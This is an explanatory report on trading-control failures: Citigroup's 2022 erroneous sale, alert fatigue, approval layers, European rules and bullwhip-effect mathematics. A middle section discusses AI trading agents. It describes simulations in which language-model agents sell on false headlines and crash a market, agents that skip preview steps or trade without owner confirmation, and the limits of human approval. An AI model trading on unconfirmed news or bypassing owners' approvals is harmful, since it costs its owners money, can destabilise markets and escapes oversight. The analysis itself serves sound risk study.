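Limits on single stocks do little to stop a mistake spread over hundreds of them. Citigroup later cut its limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million, but 291 orders just below the new limit would still add up to about $73 billion. Since 2013, its New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that such a limit in London would have stopped the entire sale. Citigroup introduced one there 11 days after the incident.

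A $4 billion limit is still nearly 70 times the sale the trader intended. A mistaken $3 billion basket could pass it, and unless a limit on single stocks blocked the basket, the only remaining safeguard would be a person's response to the soft blocks.

### Warnings that people learn to dismiss

Automation bias is a tendency to trust what software displays over other evidence, or to assume that nothing is wrong if the software raises no alarm. The trader relied on a single misleading field, which fits that description, although the field also showed the number the trader expected. Alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many false or trivial ones, might explain why the trader clicked on the pop-up.

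An earlier incident on the same desk supports the second explanation. In November 2020 a trader closed a pop-up about price limits and sent a basket of orders, which took unusually long to trade. A software change had mistakenly applied clients' price limits to Citigroup's own orders. The trader said people on the desk often saw this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. This account is plausible, though it comes from one person after a mistake. Internal reviews in August and October 2020 also found that managers in share trading did not monitor how traders overrode soft blocks, so Citigroup had little idea how often traders took them seriously.

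Suppose a trader sees 20 pop-ups a day, or 5,000 a year, and one of those 5,000 signals a serious error. If each takes a minute to read, the trader must spend 83 hours reading to catch it. A bank that could lose $48 million should be willing to pay for those hours. But the trader learns from experience that dismissing a pop-up almost never matters, and research on rare targets in baggage screening suggests that attention would fade even in a trader who tried to read every one.

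Removing needless warnings is more realistic than telling traders to concentrate. If the same trader saw 100 pop-ups a year, reading them all would take less than two hours. The list of 711 warnings could also have been much shorter, because they had one underlying cause. A single line showing that the basket was 4,440 times the soft limit would have been harder to miss.

Neither regulator reports what the trader was thinking, so the case can't show how much alert fatigue or automation bias contributed. Someone might have clicked the same buttons because they were rushed or distracted on a morning when two of the usual tools had failed.

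### Monitoring on a bank holiday

The algorithmic trading system raised 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The desk that normally watched for these alerts had a post that had been vacant for a year, and its staff were on leave for the bank holiday. At 8:48, eight minutes before the trader sent the basket, the desk had handed its duties to colleagues who usually monitored clients' orders.

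Those colleagues did not act on the alerts, even though the monitoring tool linked them all to one desk and one trader. They were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market. Although their own tool showed the cause, they phoned other desks and read the news to find out why prices were dropping.

A second team watched for disorderly markets, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. Filters like this may be meant to reduce alert fatigue, but this one hid the number of alerts, which was the best sign of trouble. Software that grouped the alerts could have shown one trader selling $189 billion of shares.

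Citigroup had run into a similar problem in May 2018. A client wanted it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, but the exchange rejected both orders as too large. Monitoring staff saw only the rejected purchase, because their tool did not link related orders or rank alerts by size. Without knowing what the purchase was for, they split it in two and resubmitted the first part, for 2 million shares, just before the closing auction ended. With no matching sale, this pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

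Staff had also weakened one automatic control, which suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 they raised its threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the threshold for the next two years. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders.

### Why a later check worked

At 9:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to see whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The trader expected it to show that Citigroup stood to gain from rising prices on about $1.075 billion of shares. Instead it showed an $800 million exposure in the opposite direction, mostly in European stocks and growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30.

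The risk system could catch the error because it measured the position that the sales had created, while the faulty price field only repeated what the trader had typed. But independent information can't fully explain why the system caught the error and the trader missed it, because the final confirmation screen also showed a correct and very unexpected figure, and the trader approved it anyway.

The trader's reason for looking may have mattered more. At 9:07 the trader had a question to answer and a number to compare with the screen. The confirmation had appeared at the end of a routine sequence, after the trader had already checked the size and been falsely reassured. A better confirmation screen might require the trader to type the expected total value, then block the basket if the calculated total is very different. That would force the comparison the trader made by chance at 9:07. However,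 this conclusion rests on one person's behaviour on one morning, and it is harder to stay inattentive when the number on the screen is moving fast.

Citigroup was lucky that the trader looked, because the next warning to reach anyone was the email at 9:31, and nobody answered it. At its average pace over the first 14 minutes, the algorithm would have sold about another $2 billion by then.

In 2024, two Citigroup employees missed a mistaken credit to a client's account before the bank processed it, and a third noticed afterwards that the bank's balances looked wrong. Here too, someone checking the result caught an error that those checking the instruction had missed. Checking results is a good backstop when the firm can still undo the mistake. A bank can reverse a credit on its own books if the client has not withdrawn the money, but it usually can't take back shares it has sold on an exchange.

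### How much a second approver adds

The Revlon payment shows how several approvals can fail together. Citibank, Citigroup's main banking business, administered a loan to Revlon. It meant to send the lenders only interest but also sent them the principal, using its own money. One person entered the payment, another checked it and a third approved it. All three wrongly believed that the settings on the screen would keep the principal in an internal account.

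If each approver misses 40% of errors and approvers fail independently, a second approver reduces the misses to 16% and a third to 6.4%. But if half of the first approver's misses come from a misunderstanding that everyone shares, 20% of all errors get past every approver, however many there are, and each approver misses a quarter of the other 80%.

| Approvers | Errors missed if approvers fail independently | Errors missed if half of one approver's misses are shared |
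|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% |

The third approver barely helps in the second case. Approvers may also pay less attention because they know someone else will check. In this example, a careful person working alone catches 60% of errors. Two people who each relax enough to catch less than about 37% would together catch fewer than 60%, even if their mistakes were independent.

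Even a diligent second approver may not be worth the cost. In the purchase order example used for the break-even test, the first reviewer stops 60% of wrong orders. A second, equally good and fully independent, would stop another 24%, which is worth $1,200 per flagged order. But the second review would cost about $1,930 if it caused the same delay and as many wrong rejections as the first, so the firm would lose about $730 per flagged order. A second review is more worthwhile when errors are more common or more expensive, or when the second person has different information. For example, someone who compares the order with the client's original request could catch mistakes that the trader's screen doesn't show.

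### What the European rules require

The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading, often called RTS 6, already covered most of these problems. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the chapter the UK has kept in its own law, requires firms to count every order towards their hard limits as soon as they send it. Firms must also set limits on market and credit risk that reflect their capital, strategy and experience, and block orders from traders who lack permission to trade a product.

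The rules require the risk management function to verify the release of a blocked order. This should be a better second approval than the one in the Revlon case, because risk management is outside the trading desk and a blocked order already needs a special reason to proceed. But the requirement applies only to hard blocks, and the trader at Citigroup could dismiss all 646 soft warnings alone.

The regulation also requires a kill switch that works immediately on every trading venue the firm is connected to, but having one does not ensure that people use it quickly. In May 2021 a fault made Citigroup send about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The fault had also disabled the control that should have raised an alert, and an outside exchange noticed the orders at 14:27. Citigroup's technology staff asked a trading desk for approval before cancelling the original order, and the flow had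 stopped by 14:45. At 600 orders a second, Citigroup sent about 650,000 of its roughly 1.07 million orders after the exchange noticed the problem. It is unclear how much of the delay came from waiting for approval, but a firm can avoid that wait by deciding in advance who may stop a system without asking.

### What supervisors ask for now

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, gives non-binding guidance in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing follows a 2024 review that ESMA and national regulators began because of the "2022 flash crash in the Nordics", which evidently refers to the Citigroup sale.

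ESMA recommends that traders take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. It also recommends that repeated soft blocks alert the staff who monitor trading. Retyping is better than a single click, but it might not have helped in 2022, since the trader could have put 58 million into the same wrong field twice. The alert to monitoring staff looks more useful, if someone is free to read it.

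Hard blocks should be much more difficult to bypass. Traders may not override one, even with another person's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit, and they may not split an order to get under it. ESMA also expects value or volume limits on the original order, on each smaller order that an algorithm creates from it, and on their running total. A limit on the running total would have caught Knight's runaway orders. Citigroup lacked a limit on the whole basket, and the guidance on splitting orders doesn't clearly require one, because each stock in a basket has its own original order.

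The briefing sets a fairly strict test of independence for the people who monitor trading. The head of a trading desk does not count as independent of its traders, and a technology team does not have enough power to challenge them. ESMA also says the rules on algorithmic trading still apply when a trader authorises each order, if an algorithm has already determined part of it.

Firms should record how often each control triggers, which would reveal a pop-up that appears all day. To estimate h, the share of wrong orders that a reviewer stops, they would also need to record how often traders override the control and how many of those orders turn out to be wrong.

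The FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms found that all ten had adequate limits on orders before they reached the market. But some firms had not made clear who was responsible for those limits, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. At some firms, a few people had to handle a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse. The FCA later said, in response to an information request, that it had required two firms to provide attestations, or formal assurances about progress.

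The review relied on firms' self-assessments, data and meetings, and its published findings don't include how often people override warnings. Citigroup's history suggests caution about that kind of evidence. In November 2020 its internal auditors judged that the automatic checks in its electronic share trading, and the monitoring of the resulting alerts, were effective. An expert reviewer appointed after the 2022 sale found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but not how trades moved through all of them.

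## AI agents that trade: simulated crashes and the limits of approval

The programs at Knight Capital and Citigroup carried out orders that came from people, but an AI agent can also decide what to trade. Its owner could insist on approving every trade, but there is little direct evidence on how well that works. A simulation published in 2026, in which no humans reviewed the trades, suggests that a few hundred agents reacting to a false headline can cause a crash within minutes, and that simple automatic limits prevent most of the damage.

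### Agents at firms and in retail accounts

In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. A survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026 shows a similar pattern among UK financial firms in general. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

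Professional traders think agents will not replace them for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). The traders have an interest in that forecast, but it is consistent with the survey.

In May 2026 the US online broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to a separate trading account. The Information reports that there were more than 70,000 such accounts by early July. By late September there were over 150,000, and Robinhood opened a simpler agent inside its app to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, for example to buy $200 of a certain stock.

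Roberts also writes that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 trades per account per day, which is hard to believe. TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) describes the 30 million as tool queries, which include price lookups and other requests, so the number of actual trades is probably far smaller.

### Who approves a Robinhood agent's trades

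Approval of each trade is "turned on by default" for the agent inside the app, according to Robinhood's product page *Put institutional power to work*. Roberts describes approval as something customers can opt for. The company's page is better evidence for the default, but in both accounts the customer chooses whether to require approval.

Whether an outside agent needs approval to trade depends on the customer's instructions. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for previewing and placing an order, so an agent could apparently skip the preview. Robinhood's launch post in May promised previews only "when appropriate".

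A checkpoint is much weaker if it exists only as an instruction to the model, because the model may misread the instruction. Robinhood warns that agents can do this. A broker could avoid the problem by refusing any order that arrives without the customer's approval.

Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* is a pre-release contract for employees who tested the agent, so customers' terms may differ. Under the agreement, with approvals off, the agent could run automated tasks as often as once a minute and trade each time. Pausing the agent stopped new instructions but did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received.

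Approval also conflicts with continuous trading, one of the product's selling points. Robinhood plans to let agents trade overnight, but an agent that must wait for approval can't trade while its owner is asleep.

### A market with hundreds of agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated many agents trading the same stock without human review. They first measured how three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) respond to different market conditions. They gave each model 108 short descriptions of a market and a 300-share position, showing each description three times, and had it choose whether to buy, sell or hold.

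When the description included a false headline with bad news about the company, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without a headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if the position was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold.

The researchers then built a market for one stock with a constant true value of $100. Each agent starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, the time an existing AI trading system took to make one. The agents' decisions are staggered. They buy and sell with the probabilities measured earlier. Other simulated traders, called value traders, buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above.

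The main settings each had 50 paired runs. Runs in a pair share the same random price movements and the same shock, so any difference between them comes from the agents or the controls. The researchers tried three shocks:

- a false headline, which by itself lowers the price by only 0.1%
- a moderate sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers it by 2.6%
- a large sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, which lowers it by 9.2%, much like the flash crash of 2010

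The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents that follow DeepSeek's decisions.

| Setting | False headline | Moderate sale | Large sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
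| 400 agents, freeze and loss limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

How far the price fell after the two sales depended heavily on the model. Luna's agents had no effect on either fall, because Luna does not trade on price changes alone, and Gemini's agents deepened the fall after the large sale only to 10.8%. After the false headline, the price fell by about 9.5% with all three models.

### Why the speed of selling matters

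The 400 agents together own 120,000 shares, the same number as in the moderate sale. But when they respond to a headline, the price moves more than three times as far as in that sale, mainly because they sell faster.

The value traders buy 80 shares per second for every dollar that the price is below $100. If other traders sell S shares per second, the price falls until the value traders are buying at the same rate, which happens at S/80 dollars below $100. The moderate sale runs at 200 shares per second, so the price should fall by $2.50. The large sale runs at about 733 shares per second, so the price should fall by $9.17. Both figures are very close to the simulated results.

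If all 400 agents sell within one 240-second cycle, they sell 500 shares per second, and the same formula gives a fall of $6.25. The simulated fall is larger, probably because each agent sells its 300 shares in a single order. Several orders sometimes arrive close together, and in this market each order moves the price further once prices have become volatile. With single orders, the headline caused 200 agents to crash the market in about nine runs out of ten. Wang and Saxena define a crash as a fall of at least 5%. When the 200 agents each split their sale into four smaller orders, the market never crashed, but 400 agents still crashed it every time with split orders.

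Faster agents make the price fall further, at least in this model, so a firm would not make its agents safer by speeding them up. When the 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the large sale pushed the price down by 35.9% in a set of 30 paired runs. The agents sold again before the market had absorbed the previous sales.

### Stopping an agent or selling its shares

If the price falls within a minute by more than three standard deviations of its calm one-minute movement, the automatic freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes without waiting for the language model. The loss limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, or about $900.

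The loss limits don't fully prevent crashes set off by a headline. With 400 agents, 6% of runs still crashed because the agents sold on the headline before any of them had lost enough to trigger the limit. The freeze stops this selling because the first sharp fall in price triggers it, which blocks the remaining orders.

The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on what happens after an agent reaches it. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop order at the same 3% threshold, the share price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. The forced sales triggered one another, like the chain of stop orders that the Chicago exchange's five-second pause interrupted in 2010.

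Near-simultaneous selling explains the size of the collapse. In calm conditions, each share sold lowers the simulated price by $0.0004, so if 400 agents sell a total of 120,000 shares almost at once, the price drops by $48, even before accounting for thinner trading in a falling market. After the large sale, all 150 runs collapsed despite the freeze, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. These orders add sellers to a falling market, unlike limits that halt agents, which remove them.

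If only one agent uses a stop-loss, the sale barely moves the price and limits the investor's loss to about 3%. Stop-losses become dangerous when hundreds of investors choose the same threshold for the same stock.

The freeze also halted trading in hours without any shock. It stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times an hour on average, or about six minutes of lost trading. It stopped 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times an hour, because their purchases after small dips moved the price more. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced these false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With the loss limits also in place, the higher threshold still kept the price fall in each shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

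False halts would matter more if a person had to restart the agents each time. At 2.4 halts an hour, a six-and-a-half-hour US trading day would have about 16, nearly all of them false. The person would soon learn to restart the agents without checking, as traders at Citigroup learned to dismiss pop-ups. The simulated freeze ends automatically after ten minutes, which seems better for such frequent alarms.

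### Why the exchange pause missed the headline crash

Wang and Saxena also added limit up-limit down, the US rule that pauses a stock if its price stays at the edge of a moving band. Across the three models, the headline triggered no pauses in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

Suppose the price falls steadily by 8.2% over four minutes after a calm period. The five-minute average price is then about 3.3% lower, so the price has only just reached the edge of a 5% band around that average. It must stay there for 15 seconds to trigger a pause, and by then the agents have finished selling.

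After the large sale, the exchange rule paused trading about twice per run and reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%. The freeze and loss limits together brought the fall back to 9.2%. The exchange rule is still useful because it covers every trader, including those whose brokers have no such controls, but a broker that hosts thousands of agents should not rely on it.

### What if the owners had to approve?

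No person took part in the simulation, so its results can't show how well human approval works, but they allow a rough estimate of how many owners would have to say no. Suppose 400 DeepSeek agents each ask their owner before selling on the false headline, and owners who approve do so immediately. If a quarter refuse, 300 agents still sell. Wang and Saxena's results for smaller groups of agents then suggest how often the market would crash.

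| Owners who refuse | Agents that still sell | Runs that crash |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 300 | 100% |
| 50% | 200 | 92% |
| 62.5% | 150 | 30% |
| 75% | 100 | 2% |

One of their tests supports this estimate. They had agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it, which stopped the headline crash completely. When this check failed for half of the 400 agents, the crash occurred in 88% of runs.

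In the break-even test, each wrong order that a reviewer stops is worth the same amount. In the simulation, refusing up to half of the orders barely helps the market, and most of the benefit comes from raising the refusal rate from 50% to 75%. The refusal rate needed to prevent a crash also rises with the number of agents. With 800 agents, a rate of 75% would still leave 200 sellers, enough to crash the market in most runs.

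Review could still be worthwhile for each owner. After the headline, the owners of the 400 agents ended up 5.2% worse off on average than if they had held their shares, or about $1,560 on a $30,000 position. An owner who refused to sell would have avoided the loss, because the price recovered within minutes. Blocking a sale also helps everyone else by reducing selling pressure, unlike the pauses in the flash crash, when firms withdrew bids that other traders needed.

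It is less clear that owners would refuse. In 2000, long before AI agents, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex wiped out $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes, as some investors sold without confirming the news. When Wang and Saxena replayed that hoax, all three models sold every time.

Luna did better on two other past hoaxes, choosing to hold in 318 of 324 decisions and usually commenting that the news needed confirmation. So a model sometimes does what a careful reviewer would do. An owner adds nothing by reading only the headline the agent read, and needs to check the company's website or a second news service to contribute. A broker could show on the approval screen whether another source has confirmed the news.

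Owners who don't respond might do the most good, if the agent doesn't sell without approval. In one simulated run, the price fell to about $91 and was recovering within minutes. An owner who saw the request 15 minutes later would probably no longer have had a reason to sell.

That advantage partly reflects the assumption that the stock's true value never changes. Wang and Saxena also tested genuine bad news that lowered the true value by 8%. The agents' selling pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held. Delay would have helped again, but only because so many agents sold at once. If only one agent sells, the price doesn't overreact, so its owner gains nothing by waiting for a recovery.

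### Spreading the decisions out

Human approval would also delay each order by a different amount, since some owners would respond in seconds and others in hours. The closest test in the simulation gives each agent its own decision cycle, chosen at random between 60 and 600 seconds. With 400 agents, the share of headline runs that crashed fell from 100% to 13%, again in 30 paired runs, but with 600 agents, 97% still crashed.

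Varied cycle lengths probably explain only part of this result, because the agents are also slower, with cycles averaging 330 seconds instead of 240. Owners' delays would probably vary more than the simulated cycles do, which should spread the selling further. But orders could bunch together again if a phone alert prompted many owners to answer within the same minute, or if an overnight alert left many approvals waiting for the market to open.

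A delay raises the number of agents needed for a crash but doesn't remove the cause. Wang and Saxena found that this number also grows with the size of the market. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash every time. That is only about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood had in September, though all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and follow the same model's decisions. That condition is hard to meet for a large company's shares, but more plausible for a small stock popular online.

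Because of several other assumptions, the simulation is more useful for showing how a crash could happen than for estimating how likely one is. The agents see short descriptions instead of the full flow of market news, and most of the results rely on a table of nine answers per situation. Drawing new samples from those answers turned the fall of 17.3% into a reassuringly narrow range of about 15.8% to 18.1%, but some results for smaller shocks varied widely. When Luna instead made live decisions for each agent after the headline, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents, the same as with the table.

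Roberts did not see any of the three tested models on offer at Robinhood. Newer models might be more cautious about unconfirmed news, as Luna sometimes was, or more willing to trade. The automatic controls are easier to trust in this respect because they depend on prices and positions, not on which model is running.

### Acting alike without copying

Other research seems to contradict the idea that AI agents would rush to sell together. In a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee found that AI agents herded less than people. Herding usually means following other traders despite having information that points the other way.

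The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation can't see each other's orders, so they can't copy each other's trades. They sell after the headline because they have read the same news and respond to it in the same way. Replacing people with AI agents might make markets calmer if copying is the main cause of crashes, but more fragile if shared news and shared models matter more. Both findings can be true, depending on the shock.

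Wang and Saxena also cite a study by Ross and co-authors, in which AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together, and more capable models acted more alike. If that pattern holds in real markets, more capable models would reduce the variety of opinion that normally helps sellers find buyers.

Using different models helps somewhat. When Wang and Saxena mixed the three models equally, the large sale caused a fall of 12.8% instead of 17.3%, because Luna's agents didn't sell on price changes. But with 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market every time. Giving the agents different investment styles, such as cautious retiree or day trader, had a similar effect for DeepSeek. For Luna it backfired, because the agents told to follow price trends began to sell during falls that Luna's agents would otherwise have ignored.

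Human reviewers could restore some variety to trading decisions if they had different information and goals. A retired investor who needs cash next month and a 30-year-old saving for a pension should not give the same answer to the same request. But if both see their agent's summary and a large "approve" button, their decisions may be nearly as similar as their agents' decisions.

### Regulators disagree about the person in the loop

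Breeden said that relying on a person in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic" and that firms may need more sophisticated governance. For example, an agent that decides every four minutes makes about 97 decisions in a US trading day, and a customer who spent a minute on each would need more than an hour and a half. Most of those decisions would be to hold, so requiring approval only before a trade would reduce the burden. But in a calm market, a Luna agent might never ask for approval. Its owner would then face a first request on the day of an alarming headline, with no practice and little time.

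*BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that some firms told the Bank of England the human-in-the-loop approach is under strain. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consider overall accountability more important. An accountable manager has a reason to choose good limits before trading begins, but a reviewer who approves individual trades may have no say over those limits.

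The FSB still recommends human approval, though. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the FSB's final guidance, explains that firms should set specific, risk-based conditions under which an agent must ask a person. The FSB also dropped an earlier suggestion that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", because agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible because a manager can guess which instructions a new employee might misunderstand, but has less basis for guessing what an agent will do.

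*AI assistants for human overseers?* (Bowie, 2026) reports that speakers at a Bloomberg event in October 2026 also stressed the importance of keeping a person involved, though Bowie wonders how long that will last. These positions are closer than they sound, because a person can approve an agent's most consequential trades without approving all of them. But the simulation exposes a weakness in approval conditions based on the risk of each trade. A $30,000 sale of 300 shares is too small for most firms to flag, but hundreds of such sales at once are dangerous. No single owner could see that total, but a broker could see it across its customers' accounts.

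Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide safeguard, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The safeguard would need a better trigger than a slow-moving price band to catch a crash like the one in the simulation. The Bank of England also said its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system, had asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

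*Project Logos* (2026) is part of that work. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, is running it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will put AI agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know how the agents interpret information, how they respond to constraints over time and what makes their decisions more or less alike. Breeden said the work could also explore whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives.

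The project was still under way on 4 June 2026, and BIS's description gave no results. It studies how managers divide money between investments, so it may reveal less about sudden selling than Wang and Saxena's second-by-second market. The description doesn't mention human reviewers either. To measure what approval adds, researchers would need to show real people the agents' proposed trades, under time pressure and with some false news among the true, and record which trades they stop.

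## The beer game: why delay alone makes ordering less stable

A purchase order usually takes days or weeks to arrive, so a company buying inventory has much more time for human review than a trading firm. But review lengthens the wait, and people or software responding to old information tend to order too much and then too little. The standard demonstration is the beer game, a classroom exercise in which four players run a supply chain.

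Companies noticed the same pattern in practice, where order swings grow from the retailer up the supply chain to the factory. This is called the bullwhip effect. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, traces the name to executives at Procter & Gamble. Customers bought the company's nappies at a fairly steady rate, but retailers' orders to wholesalers fluctuated considerably, and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more.

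### Players who forget what they have ordered

The four players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill incoming orders and decide how much beer to order from the next stage up, except the factory, which decides how much to brew. An order takes at least three weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. Players try to minimise their team's total cost but may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy.

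*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper published in a journal in 1989, analysed 11 games with reliable records. The 44 players included students and senior executives. Customers wanted 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. That single change produced the following averages.

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
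| Highest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of weekly orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |

The average team's costs came to $2,028. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and the same limited information would have cost $204. Sterman fitted a version of that rule to each player's decisions:

order = expected demand + α × (S − stock − β × beer on order)

Here S is a target, α is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player counts. Stock is negative if the player owes beer, and orders cannot fall below zero. A player with a β of 0 forgets an order until it arrives. The best β was 1, which means counting all the beer on order, but the players averaged 0.34. Only five of the 44 players had a β above two-thirds.

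Two factory players show how much this matters. The factory player on a team called Grizzly had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases a week, the player ordered about two-thirds of the missing beer, then did so again in each of the next two weeks before any of it arrived. The factory's orders reached 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69 cases.

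The Suds factory faced a larger shock, with the distributor's orders rising to 50. Its player corrected only 35% of the shortfall each week and counted everything on order, so the factory's orders rose only 85% as much as the distributor's. The other player, who magnified the swing, had the same production delay.

Few players realised that they had caused the swings. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch what customers had ordered, most drew a wave that peaked between 12 and 40 cases a week. A buyer who reviews software's orders and also believes that customers cause the swings would probably ask for better forecasts, and might overlook the ordering rule. Sterman also simulated the games with each player replaced by the rule fitted to their orders, and costs fell by about 5%. The rule copied the player's usual mistakes but left out the erratic changes from week to week.

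Players' confusion about demand can't fully explain the bullwhip effect. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told players the probability of each level of demand and removed the usual operational causes, but the effect still appeared. In another experiment, they let players see stock levels along the chain, which reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

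Real companies amplify swings in demand much less than the game suggests. Bray and Mendelson studied 4,689 US public companies from 1974 to 2008 and found that, at about two-thirds of them, purchases from suppliers varied more than sales to customers. The average increase was 15.8% of the variability in demand, and the median was 6.7%. Their quarterly, company-wide figures probably smooth out some swings in individual products. Even so, the game is better evidence that people make this mistake than of how much it affects a typical firm.

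### How delay turns a correction into a swing

The simplest model of a delayed correction is

dx/dt = −k·x(t − T)

Here x is the amount of stock above target, k is the share of the gap that a buyer tries to correct per day, and T is the delay before a correction takes effect. The buyer responds to the gap as it was T days ago and ignores corrections already on their way, like a beer game player with a β of 0.

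The outcome depends on the product kT. A solution of the form e^(λt) requires λ = −k·e^(−λT), and the gap fades steadily only if λ is a negative real number. Setting u = −λT turns this condition into kT = u·e^(−u), whose right-hand side is never greater than 1/e, or about 0.37. If kT is at most 1/e, a gap that starts out constant fades without overshooting. If kT is larger, the stock swings past its target and back. These swings still fade as long as kT is below π/2, or about 1.57. At π/2 they stay the same size and each cycle lasts four times the delay, and above π/2 they grow.

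If the buyer corrects half the gap per day (k = 0.5), the two limits are delays of about 0.74 and 3.14 days. The table shows what happens when the buyer tries to remove a surplus of 100 pallets by ordering less than the warehouse sells.

| Delay | kT | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 days | 0.25 | The surplus fades and never becomes a shortage |
| 2 days | 1 | A shortage of 50 pallets by day 4, then smaller swings |
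| 4 days | 2 | A shortage of 150 pallets by day 6, then larger swings |

With a two-day delay, the warehouse recovers. If the company adds a two-day approval step and changes nothing else, the same buyer can no longer stabilise the stock, even though nobody in this example misjudges demand or places an unusually large order.

A smaller correction can offset a longer delay. Halving k to 0.25 doubles both limits, to about 1.47 and 6.28 days. With a four-day delay, the stock would then swing to a shortage of 50 pallets by day 8 and gradually settle, but recovery would take longer than with a two-day delay and the original k.

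The buyer could also count the corrections already under way. That is why the best settings in Sterman's simulations could combine a β of 1 with an α of 1, which corrects the whole shortfall every week. Good purchasing software also counts stock on order, so this equation exaggerates the danger for companies that use such software. Delay still causes them trouble, though, because it magnifies changes in the forecast.

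### What one more week does to a standard ordering rule

Many companies use an order-up-to rule, like the purchasing software with the six-week target described at the start. Here the target is L periods' worth of forecast demand, and the software updates it every period. *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Simchi-Levi, defines L as the lead time (the wait between placing an order and receiving it) plus one period.

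Suppose the forecast is the average demand over the last p periods. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, studied how much this rule increases the variance of orders. Their result is

variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Each order replaces the latest period's sales and adds any change in the target. When a new period enters the average, an old one drops out, so the forecast changes by the difference between them divided by p. The target changes by L times as much. The order is therefore (1 + L/p) times the newest demand, minus L/p times the demand that dropped out. If those two demands are independent and equally variable, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², which multiplies out to the formula. The formula says "at least" because the ratio can be higher when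 the software also adjusts safety stock as demand becomes more or less variable.

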